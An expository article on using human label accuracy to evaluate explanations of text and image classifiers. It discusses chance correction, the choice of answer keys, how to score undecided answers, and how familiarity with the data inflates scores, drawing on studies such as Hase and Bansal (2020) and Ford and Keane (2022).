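# Human label accuracy as a measure of explanation quality, and how familiarity with the data distorts it

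## What human label accuracy measures

A classifier is a program that sorts items into a fixed set of classes, such as e-mails into spam and not spam, or web pages into news, recipes and forum threads. Most classifiers for text and images today are neural networks. They learn from labelled examples by adjusting a large number of numerical parameters, and nobody can tell from reading those parameters why a particular page got a particular label. Explanation methods try to give the reason in a form that people can follow, such as a short list of words. Human label accuracy tests whether people can use such an explanation. Researchers show it to a group of readers, ask them which label belongs to it, and count the correct answers.

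Many explanations cover a single prediction, such as which ten words led a classifier to call a review negative. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language-processing systems, calls these explanations "local" and calls explanations of how a model reasons across all of its data "global". A class explanation is closer to global. It uses keywords, concepts or typical examples to describe what a classifier associates with one class.

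### From single predictions to a keyword list

*Explaining Classes through Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2021) builds explanations of classes from explanations of single predictions. Its classifier sorts English web pages into eight registers (roughly, genres), including How-to, Lyrical, Narrative and Interactive discussion. The study used 38,760 documents.

After training the classifier on part of the documents, the team ran it on the rest and used Integrated Gradients to score each word's contribution to the predicted class. This technique starts with a blank version of the text, moves towards the real text in small steps, and measures how much the classifier's output changes in response to each word along the way. From each document that the classifier had labelled correctly, the team kept the 20 highest-scoring words, then averaged each word's score over the documents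 of a class. To find stable words, they repeated the whole process 100 times with new random splits of the data and kept only words that were selected in more than 60% of the runs. They also dropped words that occur in five documents or fewer.

For Interactive discussion the top of the list reads *question, faq, forum, answer*. For the class Spoken no word survived the stability filter.

A follow-up paper, *Explaining Classes through Stable Word Attributions* (Rönnqvist, Myntti and colleagues, 2022), showed that this filter greatly affects which words rank highest. Without it, the top ten words for the class Informational description included *lollies*, *verdant* and *forebears*, which each came up in no more than 3 of the 100 runs. The word *abstract*, which came up in 98% of the runs and makes obvious sense for a class full of research papers, ranked only 45th.

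Most English speakers who saw *question, faq, forum, answer* would probably pick Interactive discussion over Lyrical. The list for Opinion looks harder because it opens with *psalms* and *weblog*, as does the one for Narrative, which contains *afp*, a clue only for readers who know that AFP is a news agency. In 2021 the team judged the lists by their own understanding of the registers, and also counted how many of a register's top 100 keywords appear in no other register's list (82 on average). In 2022 they added other computed measures, such as the average share of a class's keywords that occur in a document of that class. Label accuracy measures how often an outside reader recognises the class, which neither the team's judgement nor these counts can show.

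### The score and its correction for chance

Suppose a survey shows readers one keyword list at a time and asks which of four registers it describes. Label accuracy is the fraction of questions that readers answer correctly. An answer is correct if it matches the answer key, which contains either the true labels or the model's labels. These differ wherever the model is wrong.

A reader who ignores the lists and picks at random still gets a quarter of the answers right. To take this into account, write a for the label accuracy and c for the accuracy that guessing alone would produce:

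chance-corrected accuracy = (a − c) / (1 − c)

An accuracy of 70% with four options becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 60%. Perfect answers give 100% and guessing gives 0%. The result can be negative if an explanation leads readers to choose the wrong class.

The formula assumes that a reader knows the answer to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly at the rest. Then a = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the expression above. But real readers can have partial knowledge. Someone who can always rule out two of four options and guesses between the other two scores 50%, which the formula turns into 33% even though she never knew the answer. In addition, c does not always equal one divided by the number of options. If 70% of the reviews in a survey are positive, a reader who always answers "positive" scores 70% without reading anything. The corrected figure is therefore best used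 to compare surveys with different numbers of options, not as a literal share of things understood. It also does not correct for what readers knew before they saw the explanation.

### Why researchers count answers

Label accuracy measures whether an explanation leads readers to the right label. Ratings of clarity or helpfulness are easier to collect, but a reader usually doesn't know whether her label is right when she gives a rating, so the rating can't reflect it. Label accuracy also puts very different explanations on one scale. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that much of the field relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and asked how to compare a model that uses few features with one that uses few typical examples. Counting correct labels is one workable way to compare them, at least where both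 explanations serve the same task.

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, people use the explanation in a real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and the researcher checks whether they do better. Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task so that lay people can replace experts, which lowers the cost and allows more participants. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and uses a computed proxy for quality, such as the number of features in the model. They consider this level most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model in question.

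Label accuracy normally belongs on the human-grounded level. In forward simulation, one of the simplified tasks Doshi-Velez and Kim list at that level, people receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. A label-accuracy survey is a forward simulation if it shows an input and scores answers against the model's labels. A survey that shows only a keyword list and asks for the class is more loosely related, because readers never see an input.

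The taxonomy comes with a rule that a study's claim should match its type of evaluation. High label accuracy among students supports the claim that similar people can use the explanations to tell the classes apart, but not that the explanations would help a doctor catch more of the classifier's mistakes. Doshi-Velez and Kim suspected that expertise and time pressure change what a reader needs from an explanation, and both differ between a bedside decision and a web survey.

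### The recipe experiment

Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015) ran an early study of this kind in *The Bayesian Case Model*. Their model groups data into clusters and describes each cluster by a prototype, the real item from the data that best represents it. They compared it with latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard method that describes a cluster by probabilities over features. They used recipes because sorting them takes no special training.

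Each of 24 participants saw the ingredients of 16 recipes, without names or instructions, and chose the matching cluster for each from four to six options. Half of the questions showed each cluster as the ingredient list of its prototype, and the other half showed LDA's top ingredients for it. To keep the comparison fair, the team showed as many ingredients for LDA as the corresponding prototype had, and reran LDA from different starting points until they could recognise the true clusters in its output. Half of the participants began with the eight prototype questions and half with the eight LDA questions, to balance out learning. Two people, one of them the first author, coded the answer key by hand and agreed on every recipe. Their labels also matched those of both models, so the key gave both the true label and the model's label.

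Participants answered 85.9% of the prototype questions correctly (about 165 of 192) and 71.3% of the LDA questions (about 137 of 192), a statistically significant difference. Corrected for chance, accuracy was 81% to 83% for prototypes and 62% to 66% for LDA, depending on whether a question had four or six options. Participants spent about 32 seconds per question in both conditions, so time does not explain the gap.

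In the questionnaires, participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds of output, and Kim and colleagues concluded that people had no insight into how much better they had done with prototypes. A study that collected only ratings would have missed this difference. This is one experiment with 24 people, but it is direct evidence that ratings can fail to reflect how well people answer.

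The participants matched recipes to explanations and never had to name a class, so without the explanations they would have had nothing to choose between. Many later surveys offer class names as the options, so a reader can sometimes find the right answer without an explanation.

### "Human accuracy" in *Learning to Explain*

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) named the measure "human accuracy" in *Learning to Explain* and applied it to explanations of single predictions. Their method, L2X, trains a second neural network to select the parts of an input that carry the most information about the classifier's output. In the main experiment on text, the classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative with about 90% accuracy, and L2X selected ten key words from each review.

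The team then scored these words in two ways. To measure what they called post-hoc accuracy, they gave the classifier only the ten words, with the rest of the review blanked out, and checked whether it gave the same label. It did for over 90% of the reviews. To measure human accuracy, they showed the ten words to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked whether the review was positive or negative. They pooled several workers' answers for each of 500 reviews, and the result matched the classifier's label for 84.4% of them. In a second experiment, which used a different classifier and a single selected sentence instead of ten words, human accuracy was 77.4%.

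Chen and colleagues compared the 84.4% with 83.3% for people who had read the full review, and took this as a sign that the key words help people understand the model. The difference is small and the 83.3% comes from a separate study, so the comparison is weak evidence that people label more accurately from ten words than from the whole text. Correcting for chance with two labels reduces 84.4% to about 69%, well below the corrected score of the recipe prototypes, although the raw percentages are nearly the same.

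Workers called a review neutral when the selected words contained no sentiment, or as many positive words as negative ones. Chen and colleagues left these reviews out of the calculation, so their human accuracy is the share of correct answers among reviews labelled positive or negative. This is higher than the share among all reviews.

A later study shows how much excluding neutral answers can matter. In *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) asked 30 university students to judge 50 film reviews from ten key words each, using only reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. They compared their own method, AIM, with L2X and with LIME, an older method that fits a simple linear model around each prediction. They too excluded neutral answers, but they reported how many there were. The last column below multiplies the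 published accuracy by the share of answers that were not neutral, which approximates the score if every neutral answer counted as a miss.

| Method | Human accuracy without neutral answers | Neutral answers | Approximate accuracy over all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90.10% | 8.41% | 83% |
| L2X | 83.03% | 12.22% | 73% |
| LIME | 84.13% | 19.22% | 68% |

LIME scores slightly higher than L2X on the published measure but lower when all questions are counted, because students could not decide on a label for almost a fifth of LIME's word lists. An explanation that leaves its reader undecided has failed at this task, which is a good reason to include those questions in the denominator.

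### Faithfulness and plausibility

Chen and colleagues acknowledged that their experiment assumes the key words convey an attitude to the film, so that a person can infer the sentiment from them. The classifier therefore has to associate the words with roughly the same sentiment as a person does. If it does not, label accuracy can be badly misleading about the classifier.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They regard a plausible but unfaithful explanation as possibly the worst case, for instance when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Lyu and colleagues point to studies in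 which such explanations hid a model's reliance on race or gender, and note that researchers still have no agreed way to measure faithfulness.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users soon trust the nicer-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgements of quality or human-made labels, since both bring in people's ideas of what the model ought to do. They are more lenient towards forward simulation, which they mention as a way to check whether an explanation leads to the same decisions as the model. If readers keep predicting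 the wrong output, there is some reason to suspect that the explanation is unfaithful, but they could also fail because a faithful explanation uses terms they don't understand.

An invented example shows how much the two qualities can differ. A classifier sorts web pages into recipes, match reports, song lyrics and product pages. All the recipes in its training data came from one cooking site, which prints "jump to comments" and "save to my box" at the foot of every page, and the classifier has learned to recognise recipes by that footer alone. Method A doesn't use the classifier and just lists words that people associate with the name of the class: *flour, oven, simmer, tablespoon*. Method B lists the words that determine the classifier's output: *jump, comments, save, box*. Each list goes to 100 readers, who choose among the four classes. With A's list, 97 choose "recipes", and with B's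 list, 40 do. After chance correction, the scores are 96% and 20%.

A therefore scores far higher on label accuracy, although it would have produced the same list for any classifier with a class named "recipes". When a recipe comes from another site, the page lacks the footer, so the classifier labels it a product page, while a reader who has studied A's list confidently predicts "recipes". A survey that included such pages and scored answers against the model's labels would have exposed the problem. If all the pages had come from the original cooking site, A would have passed whichever labels the researchers used for scoring.

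## Choosing the question and the answer key

The choice of pages and answer key, which researchers make before recruiting readers, decides whether a survey exposes method A in the recipe example. Researchers also decide whether readers see the item, whether they see the class names, and how to treat an answer of "cannot tell". Each of these decisions changes what a high score means.

### True label or model label

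The answer key should depend on the purpose of the explanation. It should contain the true labels if people are using the classifier to help them sort product reviews, and the classifier's own labels, including the wrong ones, if they need to predict what it will do next.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, used both answer keys to compare nine explanation methods. One classifier sorted Amazon product reviews into positive and negative, and another sorted abstracts of scientific papers into computer science, mathematics and physics. To test whether explanations justify a prediction, they showed readers only the three words or phrases that a method had picked as evidence and asked them to name the class. An answer was correct if it matched the model's label. To test whether explanations help people check uncertain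 predictions, they showed readers the predicted class, the model's probabilities and the evidence for and against, but not the text. They scored these answers against the true label because the goal was to catch the model's mistakes. In another task, readers saw the same text with highlights from a good model and a worse one, and chose the more reasonable model. No method did well on this task, where the best average score was 0.12 on a scale from −1 to 1.

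Either key can reward the wrong kind of knowledge. Suppose there are two classes and the classifier mislabels a share e of the items in a survey. A reader knows nothing about the classifier, but recognises the true label with probability t, whether or not the classifier got the item right. She matches the model on correctly classified items when she is right, and on mislabelled items when she is wrong:

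accuracy against the model's labels = (1 − e)t + e(1 − t)

If the survey contains only correctly classified items, e is 0 and her accuracy is t. The two keys are then identical, so nobody can tell from her answers whether she understands the model or just the subject. If the classifier mislabels 10% of the items and t is 95%, she still scores 86%. But if it mislabels half of them, the expression becomes t/2 + (1 − t)/2, which is 50% for any t. Knowing the true label then doesn't help, so a reader who reliably scores above 50% must have learned something about the model.

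The true-label key has the opposite weakness, because a reader can copy the model's prediction and score 1 − e. Balancing the items by model correctness also reveals this copying. The model had misclassified half of the texts in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study. In the task on uncertain predictions, explanations made of random words scored 0.53 on the reviews that the model had classified correctly and −0.43 on the others. LIME scored 0.50 and −0.45. Readers apparently followed the prediction on the screen regardless of the evidence shown with it. Both methods scored close to zero over all reviews, but a survey of only the correctly classified reviews would have made random words look like a helpful explanation.

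In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) showed 40 images to 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners, and asked both whether they would call each one a zebra themselves and whether they expected the model to. One group had no explanation. A second had a class explanation, which showed how much concepts such as "striped" and "horse shape" generally count towards the class zebra. A third had the class explanation and concept scores for each image. The groups predicted the model's answer with 69%, 65% and 82% accuracy respectively, so the class explanation alone did not help.

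Schrouff and colleagues used the participants' own labels to split these results by whether the model was right. The scores for single images brought the clearest gain where the two answer keys agree, on images that the model had labelled correctly. Accuracy on those images was 84% with the scores and 66% without them. On the 11 images that the model had got wrong, accuracy was 74% with the scores and 68% without them, and the difference was not statistically significant.

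A survey that shows only a keyword list has no item that the model could have mislabelled. Its answer key is the class that the researchers made the list for, and a high score means that readers recognise that class. How the researchers built the list determines whether it also covers the model's mistakes. Rönnqvist and colleagues used only documents that their classifier had labelled correctly, so their lists omit words that appear only in documents it mislabelled. To find out whether such lists help people predict the model's labels, researchers have to add items for the model to label and score people's answers against those labels.

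### Explanation alone or with the item

If readers see only the explanation, it is their only source of information about the item, so their score supports the claim that the explanation conveys a class. In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's test of justification, LIME averaged 0.69 on reviews and 0.70 on abstracts. Random phrases from the text averaged 0.12 on reviews but 0.29 on abstracts, probably because almost any phrase from a physics paper hints at physics. A study that shows explanations alone should therefore compare them with random fragments of the same length instead of using the usual no-explanation baseline, which would leave readers with nothing to look at.

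Readers who also see the item can often answer without the explanation, so researchers need to measure how well they do without it. An explanation next to the item can also give away the model's output, since some explanations, such as LIME's, can include a predicted probability for the label. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed two tests that deal with both problems.

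### Hase and Bansal's simulation tests

In their forward simulation test, participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, but without explanations, and then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new items. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the output for the same new items again. They never saw an explanation of an item they were tested on, so the explanations could help only if participants learned something about the model that applied to other items. The change in accuracy between the two rounds is the estimated effect of the explanations.

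In counterfactual simulation, participants saw an item, its true label, the model's prediction and an edited version of the item, then predicted the model's output for the edited version. In the second round, they also saw an explanation of the original prediction. One review that the model classified as positive read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two." The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" but kept "funny" and "moment", which LIME had listed as the positive words, and the prediction stayed positive. Among participants who saw explanations from LIME or a prototype model, five of six answers were right, up from three of six in the first round.

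Hase and Bansal balanced the items so that correct and incorrect predictions of each class were equally common. In the counterfactual test, half of the edits changed the prediction. Participants had to answer every question.

The study covered two kinds of data: short excerpts from film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and census records, labelled by whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The classifiers were right on 81% to 83% of the test data. Besides LIME, Hase and Bansal tested four methods:

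- Anchor gives a short rule, such as the presence of a certain word, under which the prediction very probably stays the same.
- Prototype is a classifier that compares an item with typical examples and shows the closest one.
- Decision Boundary shows a series of small edits that ends with a different prediction.
- Composite combines the other four.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Some took a second test with a different method and dataset, which gave 39 tests and 2,166 answers in total. The table shows accuracy before explanations and the percentage-point change afterwards. It includes the same answers twice, grouped first by data and then by type of test. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

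| | Film reviews | Census records | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision Boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 comparisons. The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for LIME on census records runs from about 2 to 20 points, and the data for every method are compatible with a real gain of five points on film reviews. Participants answered the same questions twice, and no group repeated them without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain. The study shows that large benefits were rare,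 but it doesn't rule out moderate ones.

Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME and Composite got the highest ratings, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more correct answers. On film reviews, they estimated that a rating of 5 instead of 4 changed accuracy by between −2.9 and +5.2 points. This fits the recipe experiment by Kim and colleagues, where people did better with prototypes but did not prefer them.

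### Class names visible or hidden

Readers who see class names can use everything they associate with those names, so they will connect *flour* and *oven* with "recipes" whether or not the classifier does. A high score with visible names is evidence that people can link the explanation to a class they already know. Users of the system often need this, but we can learn little about the model from it.

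Researchers can instead call the classes A, B, C and D, show readers an explanation of each, and ask them to assign new items to the classes. The recipe experiment used this design because its clusters had no names. A high score then means that readers can sort items using the explanations.

Showing readers whole pages and four unnamed lists could change the result of the invented comparison between the two keyword lists. Method B's list (*jump, comments, save, box*) did badly when readers had to connect it with the word "recipes", but readers who see the pages could spot the footer and match it to the list immediately. Hiding the names does not remove prior knowledge, however, because anyone who reads *flour, oven, simmer* can guess the class.

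*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) kept the names but chose classes that people can hardly tell apart. Its classifiers sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake with 88% and 90% accuracy, while people get about 60% right. By the formula above, a reader who is right 60% of the time and knows nothing about the model would agree with either classifier on about 58% of the reviews. The groups without explanations agreed with the classifiers on 53% and 57%, which left plenty of room for explanations to raise agreement.

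None of the explanations significantly improved this score, although participants could edit the training reviews and watch the prediction change. Arora and colleagues also asked participants to edit reviews to make the model less confident, and a class explanation helped with this task when the model was BERT, a neural language model and one of the two classifiers. The explanation listed the 20 words most typical of each class, and participants also saw highlights in the reviews. Both came from a simple model trained to imitate BERT. In the test phase, when all explanations were hidden, these participants reversed the prediction for 31.6% of the reviews, compared with 12.4% in the group without explanations. But they named the model's label correctly 55.7% of the time, compared with 57.1% in the other group. They had learned which words push the model toward each label, but not how the words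 of a whole review combine to produce one. Readers can therefore learn something about a model even when their label accuracy does not improve.

### Which items to include

Vo and colleagues used only correctly classified reviews to avoid confusing their participants. This choice makes the two answer keys identical, and it can also hide differences between methods. In Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's test of justification, LIME scored 0.74 on correctly classified product reviews and 0.64 on misclassified ones. DeepLIFT, a method that traces the model's output back through the network to the words, scored 0.47 and −0.01. LIME's lead was therefore 0.27 on the correctly classified reviews and 0.65 on the misclassified ones.

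Balancing the sample is harder with more than two classes. If there are four classes and the classifier mislabelled half of the items, a reader who always knows the true label still matches the model on 50%, twice as often as by guessing. To bring her down to 25%, researchers need a sample in which the classifier got three quarters of the items wrong. For K classes, that share is 1 − 1/K, and the wrong labels must be spread evenly over the other classes. An accurate classifier may not make enough mistakes to fill such a sample, and the items it gets wrong may be unusual. Among Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's misclassified abstracts, even random phrases tended to lead readers to the model's wrong label, which suggests that these abstracts resemble work from another field.

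A balanced sample also contains far more mistakes than users will meet in practice. Researchers can correct for this if they report separate scores for the items the model got right and the items it got wrong. If readers correctly predict the model's label for 85% of the first group and 55% of the second, their score on a balanced sample is 70%. For a classifier that is wrong 10% of the time, their expected score in everyday use is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 55% = 82%. The balanced score is better evidence of what readers know about the model, while the weighted score estimates how often users will predict its label correctly in practice.

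In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) used only photos that the model had mislabelled. They showed online workers a photo and its true label, told them that an algorithm had misidentified it, and asked which wrong label the algorithm had given. The five options were that label and four others drawn at random from the 1,000 labels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. Some workers also saw five saliency maps, which mark the parts of a photo that most affect the model's prediction. Because workers already had the true label, they could not get the answer right just by recognising the object.

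The maps lowered the workers' accuracy. In the first experiment, workers chose correctly 73% of the time with maps and 81% without, but the two conditions used different photos, and many workers took part in both. Shen and Huang then ran a stricter version with the same 200 photos in both conditions and separate groups of workers. Accuracy was 63% with maps and 73% without. Altogether, 150 workers gave 3,800 answers, and both differences were statistically significant.

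The maps mainly reduced accuracy on two types of mistake. In the stricter experiment, accuracy fell from 84% to 66% when the model had confused things that look alike, and from 59% to 41% when it had relied on the background, for example by labelling a bathroom photo "shower curtain" when there wasn't one. With random alternatives, the model's label was probably often the only option that resembled the photo, which would explain why workers did so well without maps. The maps may have distracted them from comparing the options with the photo. The result is good evidence against showing lay people these five maps together to explain a mistake, but it doesn't show whether one map alone would help, or whether maps help when the model is right.

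Researchers can also select a sample based on the explanation instead of the model. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied a classifier of scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens. The explanation for each class was a list of weighted concepts, such as "bed" with a positive weight and "sofa" with a negative one. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a photo, while the interface added up the weights for four classes. They then chose the class they thought the model had predicted. The 125 participants were split into groups that worked with 8, 16 or 32 concepts and a comparison group that saw ten example photos per class instead.

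| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per photo | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| Example photos | – | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated accuracy from the class that scored highest based on the concepts a participant ticked, not from the participant's final choice. They also used only photos for which ticking the concepts correctly leads to the model's label, which excludes photos where the explanation is wrong about the model. The accuracy therefore shows how well people can apply the explanation where it works.

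Even under these favourable conditions, concepts had little or no advantage over example photos, given how widely individual scores varied. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend no more than 32 concepts, based on recognition, time and preferences rather than accuracy, which hardly changed between 8 and 32. Most participants (82%) preferred explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64.

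### Scoring "cannot tell"

In the survey by Vo and colleagues, L2X overtakes LIME when neutral answers count as failures, scoring roughly 72.9% to LIME's 68.0%. These figures are approximate because the published accuracy is averaged over students, and multiplying two averages does not exactly reproduce a score over all answers.

Counting neutral answers as failures may seem harsh, since a student forced to choose would sometimes be right. Let a be the published accuracy, n the share of neutral answers, and w the credit for each of them:

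score = a(1 − n) + wn

For L2X this gives 72.9 + 12.2w, and for LIME 68.0 + 19.2w. LIME leads only if w is above about 0.7, which would require students to get more than about 70% of their undecided cases right, well above the 50% expected from guessing. With half credit, AIM scores about 87%, L2X 79% and LIME 78%. The change of order doesn't depend on counting undecided answers as wrong, although half credit leaves the gap between L2X and LIME too small to mean much.

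Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni included the reader's confidence in the score. A confident answer earned 1 if correct and −1 if wrong, an unsure answer earned 0.5 or −0.5, and "no preference" earned 0. With two classes, a guess also earns 0 on average, so readers who guess and readers who choose "no preference" can expect the same score. With three classes, a confident guess earns 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 on average, so a reader who admits that she can't tell does better than one who guesses. For plain label accuracy with K equally likely options, giving "no preference" a credit of 1/K treats both readers alike. After correction for chance, a "no preference" answer then adds nothing to the score.

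Hase and Bansal did not let readers abstain, because abstentions favour explanations that apply to few cases. An Anchor rule about the word "bittersweet" is no help with a review that lacks the word. If readers may skip such reviews and researchers leave them out of the score, the rule can look excellent on the few that remain. Requiring an answer to every question prevents this, but it mixes guesses with knowledge. Researchers can separate the two by asking whether each answer was a guess. They can then report accuracy over all questions alongside the share of guesses, to show how often a method leaves its readers undecided.

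## How earlier exposure raises the score

Even with a well-chosen question and answer key, the score depends on who answers. Someone who reads recipes every day can do well with almost any explanation of a recipe classifier, and so can someone who took last month's survey on the same pages. A familiarity effect is a change in label accuracy caused by what people knew or had seen before they read the explanation. If it helps all the methods being compared equally, they look better and more alike than they are. If it helps one more than the others, the worse method can rank first.

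### Four routes

Suppose a team tests two explanation methods on the web-page classifier from the recipe example, one in March and the other in April, with the same 30 students. In April, the students can get answers right for several reasons unrelated to the April explanations.

General knowledge of the subject helps the students in both months, so it doesn't favour either. A student who cooks recognises a recipe from two or three ingredients, and a football fan recognises a match report from the word *offside*. Such knowledge does distort a comparison when different people test each method, for instance when a team tries its new method on colleagues and compares the result with a published score from online workers.

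By April the students also remember the dataset. One of them may recall that the page about cast-iron pans was a product page, because the March survey revealed the right answers at the end. Even if she has forgotten every page, she may remember the list of classes, which helps her if the April survey replaces the class names with letters. If the March survey gave no feedback, she can only remember her own answers, so she may repeat her mistakes along with her correct answers.

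Practice with the task helps students even on data they have never seen. After 50 keyword lists, they know they can ignore an odd word and should look for one that fits only one class. They would take this habit into a survey about hotel reviews.

Carry-over is information from one explanation method that still helps when another method is being tested. Suppose the March method listed *jump, comments, save, box* for recipes, and the students worked out that the classifier relies on the footer of one cooking site. In April they see the other method's list, *flour, oven, simmer, tablespoon*, next to a recipe without that footer, and must say how the classifier labelled the page. The list suggests "recipes", but the students remember the footer and correctly answer "product page". Their answer raises the April method's score, even though they learned about the footer from the March method. The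 same can happen if students see both methods in one session.

Psychologists have a similar list of reasons why people score higher when they repeat an ability test. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* cites a classification by Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007) with three causes: a real increase in ability, less influence from things the test is not meant to measure, and skills specific to the test. *Different Perspectives on Retest Effects in the Context of Spatial Thinking* counts memorised answers among the test-specific skills, but notes that some tests are meant to measure memory, such as those in which people learn word pairs.

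Carry-over is ambiguous in the same way. The students who remember the footer do understand the classifier, so their April score is a good result for a team that only wants its users to understand it. But the team can learn little from that score about which method to give new users, who won't have seen the March lists.

### What a head start does to a comparison

A simple formula shows how much damage familiarity can do. Let k be the chance that a person already knows the answer to a question, and p her label accuracy on questions where she does not:

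observed accuracy = k + (1 − k)p

The correction for chance used the same expression, with guessing accuracy in place of p. Here k covers only what the reader knew beforehand, whereas in that correction it also included what she learned from the explanation. The explanation's contribution is now part of p.

Suppose newcomers answer 50% of the questions correctly with method A and 60% with method B. If people already know 40% of the answers, A scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 70% and B scores 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 76%, so B's lead shrinks from 10 points to 6. If newcomers test B in round one and the same people test A in round two, when they already know 40% of the answers (k = 0.4), B scores 60% and A scores 70%, which puts the worse method 10 points ahead.

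| k | A | B | B's lead if k is the same for both | B's lead if B goes first with k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 10 points | 10 points |
| 0.2 | 60% | 68% | 8 points | 0 points |
| 0.4 | 70% | 76% | 6 points | −10 points |
| 0.6 | 80% | 84% | 4 points | −20 points |

More generally, A overtakes B when k is greater than (p for B − p for A) / (1 − p for A). This threshold is 0.2 in the example. If newcomers scored 80% with A and 90% with B, the threshold would be 0.5, because A would have less room to improve.

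Even when familiarity is the same for both methods, it narrows the gap between their scores, which makes the difference harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about 385 independent answers per method. For the 6-point difference, it needs about 855.

The formula treats knowing an answer beforehand and getting it right from the explanation as independent, but they often go together, because the questions people already know tend to be easy ones that the explanation would have helped them answer anyway. Method A's score stays at 50% if people would have got all the questions they already know right with A, and rises to 90% if they would have got none of them right. The 70% in the table is halfway between these extremes.

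The formula also assumes that what people know agrees with the answer key. This fails if they know the true labels and the key contains the model's labels. In a balanced sample with two classes, a known true label matches the model's label half the time. With k = 0.4, A scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 50%, the same as with newcomers. B scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.60 = 56%, which is 4 points lower than with newcomers. Familiarity can therefore reduce a score, although the gap between the methods still shrinks to 6 points.

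Finally, the formula holds p fixed, but practice raises it. Someone who has learned to read keyword lists gets more out of the next list, even without knowing any answers in advance. Practice may also help one method more than another. A chart of weighted concepts probably takes longer to get used to than a list of words, so its first-round score may understate how useful it becomes. In that case, practice would widen the gap between the methods or even reverse it, which a shared k cannot do.

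### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, measured the influence of subject knowledge by giving the same people a familiar and an unfamiliar subject. They recruited 96 native English speakers in the United States, Britain and Ireland through the online platform Prolific. They trained an image classifier separately on handwritten Arabic numerals (the digits used in English) and on the numerals of Kannada, a language of southern India.

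Each participant judged 42 classifications, 21 from each set of numerals. The screen showed a handwritten numeral, the classifier's label for it, and the three most relevant training examples as an explanation. Participants rated how much they agreed that the label was correct, from 1 to 5. In each set, 12 labels were correct and 9 were wrong. Before each set, participants saw an average image of each numeral with its name, so they had something to compare the Kannada numerals with.

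Participants recognised 77% of the classifier's errors on Arabic numerals but only 43% on Kannada numerals. They recognised almost 100% of its correct labels for Arabic numerals and 90% for Kannada. These last two figures appear to leave out undecided answers, which were ratings of 3, the middle of the scale. Participants gave 96 × 12 = 1,152 ratings of correct labels in each set, but Ford and Keane calculated their percentages from 1,144 ratings for Arabic numerals and 1,097 for Kannada. If the omitted ratings count as failures, the scores are 99% and 86%.

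A single k cannot describe this result. If p is the Kannada score, k must be about 0.6 for the formula to give the Arabic score on the classifier's errors, and about 0.97 on correct labels. One likely reason is that people who don't know a subject tend to accept the label on the screen, so they score high whenever the classifier is right, and their lack of knowledge shows mostly on its mistakes. A survey that used only correctly classified items would therefore have missed most of the difference.

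The study is good evidence that subject knowledge can matter a great deal. It doesn't show whether the explanations helped less with Kannada numerals, because every participant saw explanations and there was no comparable group without them. The contrast is also extreme, since English speakers have read Arabic numerals since childhood and most have never seen a Kannada one. Two groups of online workers judging film reviews will differ far less. Participants also only judged whether a given label was correct and didn't have to name one.

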